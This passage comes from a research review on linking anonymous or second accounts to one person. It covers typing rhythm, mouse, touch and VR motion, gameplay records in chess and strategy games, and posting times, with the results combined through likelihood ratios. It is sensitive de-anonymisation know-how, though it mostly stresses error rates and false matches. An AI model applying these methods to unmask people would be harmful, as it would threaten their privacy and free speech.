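An observer linking accounts should expect higher error rates than these. Acien and colleagues calculated the rate separately for each person and averaged the results, which in effect gives each person the threshold that suits them best. The participants were also copying sentences in a typing test. When Acien and colleagues tried the desktop network on recordings of ordinary computer use collected over two and a half years, its equal error rate was 26.8%. Using more and longer samples lowered this to 17.2%. The researchers who collected those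 recordings had reached about 10% with a method trained on the same data, so part of the problem was that TypeNet had not been trained on typing of this kind.

Some of the phone network's apparent ability to recognise people may come from what they typed rather than their rhythm. The network tended to give closer embeddings to samples with similar text, while the desktop network did not.

### The Keystroke Verification Challenge

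The Keystroke Verification Challenge (KVC) is an ongoing competition that grew out of a 2023 contest. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes its rules and results. The competition uses typing data from more than 185,000 people in the two Aalto collections, and tests each entry on 15,000 desktop users and 5,000 phone users whose data was not used to train it.

The best of the eight entries, from a one-person team at the University of Buenos Aires, had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktops and 3.61% on phones. The gap between the two kinds of keyboard was much larger for TypeNet. The organizers' own desktop entry, a recurrent network like TypeNet, had an error rate of 6.76%.

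These rates use one threshold for everyone. With the best threshold for each person, the winning desktop rate would be 0.77% and the organizers' rate 2.71%. The rates with a common threshold are a better guide to account linking, because an observer who doesn't know which accounts belong together can't work out the best threshold for each owner.

The results at stricter thresholds are more useful for judging a search.

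| Share of different-person pairs accepted | True matches missed, desktop | True matches missed, phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.1% | 44.2% | 63.6% |

In a pool of 10,000 desktop users, the strictest of these thresholds would accept about ten strangers and have a 56% chance of accepting the right person. The winning entry also ranked the right person first 98% of the time, but the test had only 20 samples from other people for each person.

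Strangers can have similar typing rhythms because they share an age group or gender. In one entry, the scores for pairs of strangers depended strongly on whether the two people belonged to the same demographic group, though the effect was weaker in the other entries. A false match may therefore be someone who resembles the true owner in other ways too, a weakness that typing rhythm shares with writing style.

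### The 2020 study of anonymous posts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Morales, Acien and colleagues (2020) proposed using typing to identify people who spread false information anonymously, in *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic*. A site would compare the typing behind an anonymous post with the typing behind accounts whose owners are known. It could then recognize a banned person who had opened a new account.

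The experiment used the first version of TypeNet and the 100,000 desktop users left out of its training. Morales and colleagues treated ten of each person's sentences as posts from a verified account and the other five as anonymous. For each candidate, the program averaged the 50 distances between the ten verified sentences and the five anonymous ones, then ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest. The true author was always among the candidates, and the program had no option to report no match.

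| Candidates | Right person ranked first | Right person in top 50 | Right person in top 100 | Ranked first after narrowing by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 95.9% | 98.9% | 52.6% |
| 10,000 | 8.1% | 59.2% | 73.1% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.8% | 21.8% | 31.3% | 10.9% |

Each tenfold increase in the pool cut the share of correct first guesses to less than a third of its previous level. In a pool of 100,000, the share was 1.8%, which is still about 1,800 times better than chance. Morales and colleagues point out that 1,800 people would be correctly identified. But the program would also have named the wrong person for the other 98,200, and the study did not test whether a confidence score could separate correct guesses from wrong ones.

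The last column shows the effect of removing candidates who typed in a different country from the author. A site can often estimate a visitor's country from their network address, but a virtual private network (VPN) hides that address and can make the estimate wrong.

Morales and colleagues conclude that typing can rule out more than 90% of the candidates while keeping the right one. In a pool of 100,000, a 90% reduction leaves 10,000 people. Typing could therefore help an investigator who has other evidence, but it could not by itself identify someone in a pool of that size.

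The better version of TypeNet improved results for small pools. Acien and colleagues report that it ranked the right person first 67.4% of the time among 1,000 desktop users, or 84.0% after narrowing the pool by country. Among 1,000 phone users, it did so 25.5% of the time. The researchers did not report the same test for 100,000 people.

Acien and colleagues also argue that TypeNet could work "at an Internet scale", because its equal error rate barely changed between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Their argument holds for verification, but a search still produces more false matches as the pool grows.

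Identification is easier with much more typing from each person. Sharma and colleagues correctly identified the typist 93% of the time in a closed set of 148 people, who averaged more than 17,000 keystrokes each, compared with about 750 for the Aalto participants. An active forum member might well produce 17,000 keystrokes, but 148 people is a very small pool of candidates.

### A different day, keyboard or language

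In the Aalto data, each person typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device. The results for TypeNet, the KVC and the 2020 study therefore do not show how well matching works when the day or keyboard changes, and at least one of these would differ between most pairs of accounts.

In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes as more time passes between typing samples. They used recordings of 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords once a week for eight weeks, and compared four methods, including the scaled Manhattan distance and a network modelled on TypeNet. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6 to 27.2% when the samples came from the same week, and from 25.5 to 37.1% when they were seven weeks apart. Every method became less accurate as the gap grew, but the method that was most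 accurate at the start remained so.

The rates were high from the beginning, at least partly because the passwords had only about 6 to 12 characters and the networks learned from only about 51 people at a time. The increase is more relevant to account linking than the starting level, although it may differ for long posts. It would matter most for someone who abandons an account and opens another months later, because if two accounts are active at the same time, an observer can compare typing from the same week.

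Changing computers had little effect in this study. In the fifth week, the participants switched from university computers to their own because of a COVID-19 lockdown. The switch added about half a percentage point to the probability of an error, while each additional week between samples added 1.7 points.

Moving between a phone and a tablet is a larger change. Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication*, tested 114 people who had typed on both, using samples of 150 keystrokes. Their best system trains a small network for each person to convert phone typing into an estimate of how the same person types on a tablet. Its equal error rate was 14.2%.

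This approach suits a bank whose customer has registered both devices, but is poorly suited to account linking. Training the converter requires typing samples from both devices already known to come from the same person, which is what the observer is trying to find out. The 14.2% is therefore probably too optimistic for linking an account used on a phone to another used on a tablet.

Posture affects recognition on phones too. Acien and colleagues cite a study by Crawford and Ahmadzadeh in which recognising people across sitting, standing and walking worked only slightly better than guessing. Detecting the person's position first improved the results considerably.

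The effect of changing language is less clear. A second language changes which keys follow one another, and a person may type it less fluently. The Aalto participants all typed English sentences, so the main results do not cover someone who writes in English on one account and Spanish on another. In 2022 Wahab and colleagues published a dataset of typing in two languages and on several keyboards, which researchers can use to study such changes.

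### Who can record typing

A website can time visitors' typing on its own pages. Morales and colleagues point out that the major browsers require no special permission for this, so a visitor sees no warning. The Tor Browser makes the clock less precise, a defence discussed in a later section. The site has to record the times as the person types, because it can't recover them from an old post.

A company whose script runs on several sites can record typing on all of them. The study of 15,000 websites described earlier found that keystroke listeners from outside companies are common.

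A phone app can record the timing of keystrokes typed inside it. A keyboard app, or malware that logs keys, can do this across many apps. Malware on a computer hardly needs typing rhythm to link two accounts, since it can often detect logins to both from that computer. Rhythm becomes useful when several people share the computer or one person uses several devices.

Someone who only reads the posts has no data on typing rhythm or pointer movement. Reposting involves no typing, and when a user pastes in text from another program, the site can't record the rhythm in which the user typed it.

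Linking accounts on different platforms by typing requires recordings from both. The two platforms could share their data, a company could have a script on both, or a program on the person's device could record everything they type. A platform comparing its own accounts needs only its own recordings, so the simplest case is recognising a banned user who returns. Morales and colleagues recommend typing partly because a banned user can change devices to avoid recognition, but nobody in their experiment changed devices.

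In *Spotting Fake Profiles in Social Networks via Keystroke Dynamics*, Kuruvilla, Daley and Kumar (2023) tested whether typing rhythm could match people across platforms. They had 26 people watch short videos and post their reactions on Facebook, Instagram and X, producing 468 posts. Their program learned each person's typing from one platform and looked for the same person on another. The right person came first in 79 to 88% of cases on average, depending on which platform supplied the training data, and was in the top five in 88 to 92%.

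The test shows that switching websites does not by itself eliminate a person's typing rhythm, but it leaves out most of the other differences between real accounts. Everyone typed on the same laptop, usually on a single day, and wrote about the same videos on every platform. A program on the laptop recorded the keystrokes, so the test did not require getting recordings from three companies.

Shadman and colleagues say that keystroke recognition has had limited practical use so far, despite its low cost. Morales and colleagues proposed using it to fight misinformation, but warn that misuse would threaten privacy and free speech.

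### Mouse and touch movements

A site can also record how its visitors move the pointer. A program can use the recorded positions and times to calculate the speed of a movement, how much its path curves, and how long the person holds the button during a click. In *User Authentication Through Mouse Dynamics* (2013), Shen, Cai and colleagues had 37 people repeat the same set of mouse actions. After an average of 11.8 seconds of movement, their method wrongly accepted 8.74% of attempts by other people and wrongly rejected 7.69% of those by the right person.

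Repeating a fixed set of mouse actions is like typing the same password each time. On a forum, people move the pointer between different links and buttons, so differences in page layout can hide differences between people or be mistaken for them. Error rates measured on a fixed task are therefore likely to be lower than those for ordinary browsing, especially if the two accounts are on sites with different designs.

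Touchscreens can provide more information than a mouse or an ordinary keyboard. A phone app can record where a finger lands within each key and, with the phone's motion sensors, how the phone turns at each tap. Acien and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Kang that combined these measurements with typing times. With one known sample of about 200 keystrokes per person, the study reached an equal error rate below 0.05% among 50 people, in both English and Korean.

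That is far below TypeNet's 9.2% on phones, which was achieved using only key codes and times. But with 50 people and 20 samples from each, a rate this low is based on very few errors, so it is a poor guide to accuracy among thousands of users. Gascon and colleagues also combined typing with motion sensors, but they tested more than 300 people and got an equal error rate of about 10%.

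## Recognising players by how they play

Many games record every match, and these records show habits that players repeat. A chess player returns to the same few openings, and a strategy game player keeps using the same keyboard shortcuts. Recordings of typing and pointer movement usually stay with the company that made them, but game records are often public, so a stranger can study them years later.

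### What a game record contains

A chess record lists the moves and, on Lichess, the time left on each player's clock. Video games often save a replay, a file the game can use to reproduce the whole match. *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) describes the replays of three games. In StarCraft II, where each player commands an army, a replay contains every command, its target and the movements of the player's camera. In Dota 2, a contest between two teams of five, it contains all ten players' orders. Replays of Counter-Strike 2, a team shooting game, include button presses, the direction each player was facing and raw mouse movement, on a clock that ticks 64 times a second.

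Gameplay data reflect physical habits, such as how someone moves a mouse, and decisions, such as which chess opening to play. A single decision is weak evidence of identity because thousands of people start a game with the same move. Several hundred decisions can form a distinctive profile, much as the rates of common words do in writing.

### One model for each chess player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a typical human would make. They made a copy for each of 400 Lichess players and trained it further on that player's games. To identify who had played a set of games, they ran all 400 models on it and chose the player whose model predicted the moves best. The table shows how often they chose correctly. A random guess would be right 0.25% of the time.

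| Games available | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Each model was only 4 to 5 percentage points better at predicting its own player than at predicting others, but a small advantage adds up over many moves. If a model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of a stranger's, the expected scores over 100 moves are 55 and 50. Chance variation is about 5 either way, so one of the 399 wrong models will probably beat the right one. Over 3,600 moves, roughly what 100 games might contain, the expected scores are 1,980 and 1,800, a gap of 180, while chance variation is about 30.

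McIlroy-Young and colleagues also derived a number of moves, m, that is always enough under simplified assumptions:

m > (24 / ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

Here n is the number of candidates, ε is the model's relative advantage on its own player (0.1 in the example) and δ is the acceptable chance of a mistake. With 400 candidates and a 10% chance of a mistake, the formula gives about 19,900 moves. The real experiment needed far fewer, because the formula covers the worst case.

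According to the formula, a pool ten times larger requires only about 5,500 more moves. But the formula assumes that every wrong model has the same disadvantage, so it doesn't account for the lookalikes that a larger pool is likely to contain.

Mistakes identify players about as well as all their moves do. Using only blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, the researchers identified players with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% using all moves. That difference amounts to two or three of the 400 players, though the researchers suggest that mistakes are the most revealing moves. Blunders probably work so well partly because there are many ways to go wrong, while strong moves are often obvious to everyone.

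This method needs many known games from each candidate. All 400 players had at least 20,000 games on Lichess. For people with only 1,000 games, the personal model predicted moves less accurately than the general one (49.7% against 52.7%). A searcher could therefore start from a handful of games by an unknown player, but could recognise only people who had played thousands under another name.

### One network for all chess players

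A second study, *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022), removed the need for a separate model of each person. It trained a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players. The model receives each move as a picture of the board before and after, and turns a whole game into an embedding of 512 numbers. The average of a player's game embeddings represents that player. The model was trained contrastively, like the author embeddings described earlier.

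In the main test, the researchers gave the network 100 known games from each candidate and 100 games from the player to be identified, and it chose the nearest candidate. The network had not been trained on games from any of these players. The researchers compared it with a simple program that looked at only five consecutive moves from each game. The next table shows how often each was right, first with whole games and then without the first 15 moves.

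| Players to identify | Candidates | Network, whole games | Five moves, whole games | Network, late moves | Five moves, late moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very active amateurs | 2,844 | 97.9% | 92.9% | 86.0% | 24.4% |
| Top-ranked players | 2,157 | 55.4% | 65.1% | 30.8% | 3.9% |

Most of the 98% accuracy on whole games comes from openings, since the simple program reached 93% from the first five moves. Among top-ranked players, the simple program was more accurate than the network, which was trained only on amateur games. The network's main advantage comes later in the game, when players face positions they have not memorized.

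Openings still matter later in the game, because they shape the position that follows. A network trained only on moves from the 15th onwards identified 39% of 232 players. The main network, whose training included openings, identified 99% of them from the same late moves.

A player who changes openings can look like a different person. The researchers split each player's games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the two sets were as far apart as the games of different people. The researchers did not test how often the network could still match the two sets, but someone who plays different openings on a second account would presumably be harder to find.

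Accuracy rose steeply with the number of games and began to level off at about 50 from each side. It fell as the pool of candidates grew. Using only late moves, the network identified 95% of players among 400 candidates, 74% among 9,465 and 54% among 41,184. The larger pools also included less active players, so pool size may not explain the whole decline. Skill differences explain little of the network's success, since it was right over 92% of the time among 522 players with nearly equal ratings.

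Both studies were closed-set tests that split the games of single accounts. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that their network could link a player's separate accounts, but they did not test this. They also split each account's games at random, so games from the same evening could end up on both sides of the split. The study with a separate model for each player is somewhat reassuring here, because its results were similar for games played in the month after the training games.

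### Hotkeys in StarCraft II

Opponents study professional StarCraft players' public games to prepare for tournaments, so many professionals practise on second accounts with "barcode" names, strings of characters that are hard to tell apart. Kotaku Australia reported on StarCraft Unmasked, a website that listed the players behind these names. Such a list shows demand for account linking, but not how many of its entries are wrong.

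Cavadenti, Codocedo and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Avatar Aliases in Starcraft 2*, tried to identify players' second accounts by their use of hotkeys, the number keys that players assign to groups of units. Their programs counted how often a player assigned, selected or removed each of ten hotkeys early in the game, and also used the player's faction, speed of play and result. Hotkey habits show up within the first few minutes, before the opponent's actions have changed the game much.

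The method uses a program's mistakes. Suppose a program trained to recognise accounts assigns 55% of account A's games to A and 45% to B, and divides B's games about equally between the two. The program confuses A and B in both directions, so they may belong to one person. If it assigned all of B's games to A but none of A's to B, that might just be because it was trained on many more games from A.

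The researchers applied this to 10,108 games from a public replay site. They did not know which accounts shared an owner, so they split some of the most active accounts in two. For two of the programs they tried, the table shows the share of these artificial pairs that appeared among the 100 most likely matches.

| Division of games between the two halves | Nearest-neighbour program | Decision tree |
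|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 91% | 93% |
| 60% and 40% | 87% | 63% |
| 70% and 30% | 27% | 8% |

Few people divide their play equally between a main account and a second one, so the last row is probably the best guide to real use. The test also gave one sign that the method can find real second accounts. In one list of the 20 most likely pairs, all but one were artificial splits or shared a name or account number. Both accounts in the remaining pair belonged to the same professional player.

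### Mouse movements and items in Dota 2

Yuen, Thomson and Don (2020), in *Automatic Player Identification in Dota 2*, tested whether a program could detect that the same person had played two matches. They used 356 matches by 93 players, all playing the same character on the same side of the map. The program compared mouse movements, match statistics such as kills and gold earned per minute, and the items each player carried. An item's position in the inventory helps identify the player because it determines which key activates the item, and players tend to keep the keys they are used to.

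The program classified 81% of pairs correctly using starting items alone, and 95% when it also used mouse movements and match statistics. Half of the pairs came from the same player, a much larger share than in a real search. In a search, a false match rate of 5% would mean about 50 false matches for every 1,000 strangers.

The 95% may also be too high for new players, because Yuen and colleagues drew the training and test pairs from the same 93 people. They assumed that one person played every match on an account, and they did not include anyone's second account. They also kept the character constant, which made the task easier because people who switch characters buy different items and play a different role. The researchers expect their method to work for other characters, but not necessarily for a mixture of them.

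Counter-Strike 2 replays contain more detailed mouse data than Dota 2 replays, so similar measurements are possible in shooting games. But recognition accuracy in one kind of game is a poor guide to accuracy in another, because aiming a weapon and directing a character across a map require different mouse movements.

### Head and hand movement in virtual reality

A virtual-reality (VR) headset has to track the head and hands continuously to display the right view. In a shared virtual world, it also sends these movements to a server and to other users' devices, which draw the person as an animated figure, or avatar. A person who changes their avatar and username still moves the same way. In *SoK*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) review 134 papers on motion privacy. They list account linking among the risks and point out that another user can record an avatar and estimate its owner's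 movements.

The largest of these experiments used Beat Saber, a game in which players swing two virtual swords at blocks in time to music. Some players upload recordings of their performances to a public leaderboard so that others can check their scores. For *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023), Nair, Guo and colleagues obtained 2.7 million of these recordings from 55,541 accounts. For each block, their program summarized the position and angle of the player's head and hands during the second before and the second after the hit.

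After training on five minutes of play per person, the program used 100 seconds of movement from a different session to pick the right account out of all 55,541 in 94.3% of cases. With ten seconds it was right 73.2% of the time, and with two seconds 48.5%. The accuracy is so high in such a large pool partly because the game makes everyone respond to the same kinds of blocks, so the program can compare how players move in similar situations.

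The program recognised players partly by body size. The eight most useful measurements mostly reflected height and arm length, and Nair and colleagues estimate that these alone could distinguish up to about 4,000 people. Telling more than 50,000 apart also required differences in movement, which supplied about 74% of the information the program used. Practice seems to make these movements more consistent. The program identified over 99.5% of players with at least 100 recordings, but was much less accurate for those with five or fewer, which is all that many new second accounts would have.

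The program always named someone, so the test does not measure how often it would falsely match people outside the pool. Nair and colleagues note that many players may have had more than one account in the data. Without knowing which accounts these are, nobody can calculate how often the program would link them.

### Changes in movement over time

People move differently from one day to the next. Miller, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time*, recorded 232 students in a weekly VR class over eight weeks. Their program identified 67% of recordings when trained on other parts of the same sessions, but 32% when trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two.

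Training on one minute from each of four sessions gave better results than training on 30 minutes from each of two. An observer who meets someone briefly on several days may therefore learn more about how that person moves than one who watches a single long session.

Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, used a neural network to analyse the motion of 183 of the same students. Its score for telling any two people apart, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, was about 86% when the training and test recordings were one week apart and 74% when they were seven weeks apart. More data partly made up for the delay. After training on the first six weeks, the network identified the right student 49% of the time from five minutes of a later session, and 78% of the time from two later sessions of about 25 minutes each.

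These rates are well below those for Beat Saber, even though the pool was hundreds of times smaller. The students talked, walked around and built things, so two recordings of the same student could show quite different activities. These results are probably a better guide to social VR, where people do not repeat a fixed task.

### How game companies look for second accounts

Besides comparing replays, a game company can check whether a new account shares an e-mail address, network address or hardware identifier with a banned one. Yuen and colleagues explain why these checks often fail. Dota 2 is free, so a banned player can open another account with a new e-mail address, or the player can buy an account. Network addresses change, and blocking a range of them can shut out innocent people. A hardware ban may work in the short term, but computers can pass from one person to another.

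Companies also want to know when two people use one account. Officials at a college Dota 2 tournament with $30,000 in prizes needed a tip-off to catch a player who had taken someone else's place. Yuen and colleagues propose addressing both problems by recognising players from how they play, since a player's habits are harder to replace than an account. They did not measure how often the existing checks succeed, so they argue for their method without comparing error rates.

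A company can also check for new accounts that play far better than their rating. This can reveal that an experienced player is behind an account, and the company can then move it to harder opponents without knowing whose it is. Linking the account to a particular main account requires much stronger evidence.

Claims about detection are often hard to evaluate. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, for example, praise Lichess's ability to detect bots and cheaters but give no error rate, and detecting computer assistance is a different task from finding second accounts. A count of banned accounts would not show how accurate a system is, because it gives neither precision nor recall. The measured results for StarCraft II and Dota 2 come from university researchers working with public replays, not from a company's own system.

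### From one game to another

Linking accounts across services is easiest when both offer the same game. Chess moves are the same on Lichess and Chess.com, so one network can process games from both. The top-ranked players in the test of the chess transformer came from these two sites, but the researchers did not test whether the network could match one person's accounts across them. Differences in opponents and time limits could make this harder than matching games from a single account.

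Recognising a player across different games is harder, because few decisions carry over. A preference for one chess opening, for example, has no equivalent in StarCraft. Physical movement is more likely to carry over, and VR researchers have tested this directly.

Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, had 49 people use five VR applications: two rhythm games, two shooting games and a conversation. Two kinds of neural network identified people accurately within one application but had limited success across applications. They consider the present threat to privacy "moderate at best". Participants used the same headset in one laboratory, spending 10 to 15 minutes in each application with short breaks between them. Two real accounts would usually differ in more than the game, which should make them harder to match, although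 networks trained on many more people might do better.

An earlier experiment found a similar gap. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) combined body movement with network traffic patterns and identified over 80% of people within each of four games, and about 98% in two of them. Schach and colleagues report that accuracy fell to around 30% when the same researchers briefly tested identification across two games. Each pair of games had only 30 players, so a random guess would have been right about 3% of the time. Some of the signal survived the change of game, but searching among thousands of accounts would require a much stronger one.

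## Activity times and the combination of several signals

Forum posts and game records usually include a date and time. Together, these times show roughly when an account's owner sleeps, works and goes online. They are fairly weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, but a stranger can collect them from almost any public account and combine them with evidence from writing style or play patterns.

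### Building an activity profile

An activity profile lists the share of an account's posts that fall in each part of the day. The survey *Social Media Identity Deception Detection* (2021) describes a version by Johansson and colleagues that uses 24 one-hour intervals. This version compares two accounts by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their hourly shares.

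The invented example below uses four-hour periods to keep the table short. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference clock.

| Period (UTC) | quietmill | heron_41 | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–04:00 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 04:00–08:00 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 08:00–12:00 | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 12:00–16:00 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 16:00–20:00 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 20:00–24:00 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
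| **Distance from quietmill** | | **14** | **45** |

Quietmill and heron_41 differ by 10 percentage points in each of two periods, so their distance is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The stranger posts late into the night, so the distance to that account is much larger.

The method also works without text. *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020) builds similar profiles from the times of payments on Ethereum, a public digital ledger. The game times that Lichess publishes would work equally well.

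In a later experiment on an Irish discussion forum, Johansson and colleagues added the day of the week, the month, and whether a post fell on a weekend. Broad periods such as "morning" and "night" helped most to tell people apart, and single hours helped least, perhaps because few posts fall in any one hour.

The same experiment shows that the signal works poorly for people who post rarely. The researchers took 200 active members, divided each person's posts into five parts, and trained a program to identify who wrote each part. With 100 posts per person, or 20 in each part, it was right less than 20% of the time. With 500 posts it was right more than 80% of the time, and with about 800, more than 95%.

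As with word counts, chance matters less as the sample grows, and a throwaway account with three posts has no usable profile. If someone writes 20% of their posts in the early evening, the share in a sample of 20 posts could easily be 10% or 30%, but in a sample of 500 it varies by chance by only about two percentage points.

### Time zones and shared schedules

Activity times can also suggest where people live. Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, inferred the time zones of Reddit communities devoted to particular places. Their best method compared a community's hourly activity with that of communities whose location was known. It found the exact time zone in 74% of cases, and its average error was about half an hour.

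A simpler rule assumes that a community is quietest at 4 a.m. local time. If activity is lowest at 11:00 UTC, the rule places the community seven hours behind UTC. Its estimates were off by about an hour on average. Some of the larger errors came from communities whose members live outside the place they discuss. The forum about Pyongyang, for example, is active when people outside North Korea are awake, because North Koreans can't freely use the internet.

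These results are for whole communities, in which unusual schedules average out. One person may work nights, care for a baby or travel. Della Negra and colleagues expect that analyzing individuals would require much more data per person. They cite earlier work by La Morgia and colleagues on users of dark-web forums, but describe its evaluation as limited. Even a correct time zone doesn't narrow the search much, since UTC+1 covers both Denmark and Cameroon.

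Members of a community often keep similar daily schedules, which makes the community easy to locate but its members hard to tell apart. Two strangers with office jobs in the same city may have nearly identical activity profiles. Similar hours are therefore better evidence that two accounts share an owner on a site with members all over the world than on a local forum.

*Invisible Trails* (2026) matches the exact times of posts to records of a person's web browsing. A looser definition of "the same time" found more of the true matches but ruled out fewer other people. The *BluePrint* dataset (2025) replaces the exact times of its social media posts with their order, because someone could compare exact times with outside records to identify users.

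### Putting signals on a common scale

A distance of 14 between two activity profiles and a cosine similarity of 0.9 between two writing samples can't simply be added. One way to put them on a common scale is the likelihood ratio, which forensic scientists use to express the strength of evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | same owner) / P(evidence | different owners)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one person owns both accounts, divided by its probability if two people do. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) introduces the idea with two urns. The first contains 99 red balls and one green ball, and the second contains 99 green and one red. Drawing a red ball is 99 times as likely from the first urn as from the second, so a red ball has a likelihood ratio of 99 in favour of the first.

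For accounts, the probabilities have to come from pairs of accounts whose owners are known. Suppose every same-owner pair passes a test of similar style, and 5% of different-owner pairs also pass. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20. Researchers can also calculate a ratio for each possible score. *An algorithm for forensic toolmark comparisons* (2023) does this for the marks that tools leave on surfaces, dividing how often a similarity score occurs among marks from the same tool by how often it occurs among marks from different tools.

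A ratio of 20 doesn't mean that a match is 20 times as likely as not. That also depends on the prior odds, the odds of a match before anyone looks at the evidence. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), which applies likelihood ratios to authorship, gives the rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The ratios for several signals can be multiplied together if the signals are independent both among same-owner pairs and among pairs of strangers. The probability that independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities, so this rule gives both the numerator and the denominator of the combined ratio.

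### A worked example

Suppose heron_41 has exactly one other account in a pool of 10,000, and every candidate is equally likely at first. The prior odds for any one candidate are then 1 to 9,999. Quietmill resembles heron_41 in style, activity hours and pattern of play. The table adds these signals one at a time, again assuming that every true match would pass each test.

| Evidence | Strangers who would also pass | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability of a match |
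|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Style | 5% | 20 | 20 to 9,999 | 0.2% |
| Activity hours | 25% | 4 | 80 to 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Pattern of play | 10% | 10 | 800 to 9,999 | 7.4% |

The combined ratio is 20 × 4 × 10 = 800, and the probability is 800 / (800 + 9,999), or about 7%. The three matching signals make quietmill 740 times as likely as before to be the right account, but it is still probably the wrong one. One stranger in 800 would pass all three tests, which is about 12 of the 9,999, and this evidence gives no way to tell them from the true match.

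The combined ratio would have to be about 90,000 for the probability to reach 90%. The calculation also assumes that the second account is certainly in the pool. If the chance of that (the base rate) were 10%, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.8%.

Evidence against a match belongs in the calculation too. If a difference between the accounts is ten times as likely when two unrelated people run them as when one person runs both, its ratio is 0.1, and the total falls from 800 to 80. An investigator who collects only similarities will overestimate the strength of the case for a match.

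### When signals are not independent

Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence if different people who match on one signal tend to match on another. For example, quietmill and heron_41 could be two people in an Australian gaming group whose members have picked up the same slang from one another and meet online on the same evenings.

In the worked example, 5% of strangers match in style and 25% match in hours. If these were independent, 1.25% would match in both, which gives a ratio of 80. But suppose most strangers who share the slang learned it in this group, so that 80% of them also keep similar hours. Then 5% × 80% = 4% of strangers match in both, and the ratio is only 25. The match in hours multiplies the ratio for style alone by 1.25 instead of 4.

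If the play pattern is still counted as independent, the total falls from 800 to 250 and the probability of a match falls from 7.4% to 2.4%. Even these figures may be too high, because members of a group also teach one another how to play.

Other shared backgrounds, such as a native language, can have the same effect. In Wyss and Overdorf's experiment on Reddit comments, described earlier, the wrong candidates often had the same native language as the real author. People who share a native language are also more likely to live in the same time zone, so when two accounts already match in style, similar activity hours are weaker evidence than usual that they belong to the same person.

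One remedy is to measure how often strangers match on all the signals together, instead of multiplying the figures for each signal. Another is to compare an account with strangers from its own community, who share its slang and schedule. Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*. They took 100 posts from each of a set of Reddit accounts, then looked for the same accounts among 5,000 that posted in the same community in later months, using four posts from each of the 5,000.

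Khan and colleagues' network used the text and the hour of posting, and had an equal error rate of 13.2%. At that threshold, a search for one account would wrongly match about 660 strangers. The network combines its signals into a single distance, which avoids multiplying likelihood ratios that aren't independent. But that distance isn't a likelihood ratio, and Khan and colleagues leave converting distances into degrees of confidence to future work. Language models that process whole accounts also combine different kinds of evidence, but they don't give a ratio for each part.

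### Measured gains

The next table compares three experiments that combined text with posting times. In the Irish forum test, Johansson and colleagues randomly split each member's posts from one year into two artificial accounts. In the Reddit test, Khan and colleagues also took each pair of samples from a single account, with 16 comments in each sample. In *Digital Stylometry* (2016), Vosoughi, Zhou and Roy matched real Twitter accounts to real Facebook accounts.

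| Test | Candidates | Counted as correct | Text only | Times only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish forum | 500 | First place | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Irish forum | 2,000 | First place | 71.4% | 89.6% | 93.0% |
| Irish forum | 4,000 | First place | 44.6% | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Reddit | 111,396 | Top eight | 51.2% | Not reported | 59.1% |
| Twitter to Facebook | 5,612 | First place | 27% | 10% | 31% |

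Adding a second signal never made the results worse, and in the larger pools it usually gained 4 to 8 percentage points over the better single signal. The times therefore contain some information that the text doesn't, but this doesn't show that the two are independent. Vosoughi and colleagues cite research that found a correlation between when people post and the language they use.

Posting times linked accounts far more accurately on the Irish forum than between Twitter and Facebook, although the largest forum pool was about the same size. The main reason is probably that each forum account's posts were split at random, so a busy week or a holiday affected both halves in the same way. Both halves also came from the same site, and the members studied were the forum's most active. Johansson and colleagues expected lower accuracy for real second accounts, whose posts might come from different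 periods or platforms.

The Twitter and Facebook result is a better guide to linking separate accounts, but the test still favoured the searcher. The owners had listed both accounts publicly on Google Plus and had posted at least 20 times on each during the year. Every account used as a query had a match among the candidates. The text measure compared users' choice of words, so it picked up subject matter as well as style. In an easier version with only ten candidates, the combined method chose correctly 86% of the time, while three human judges averaged 60%.

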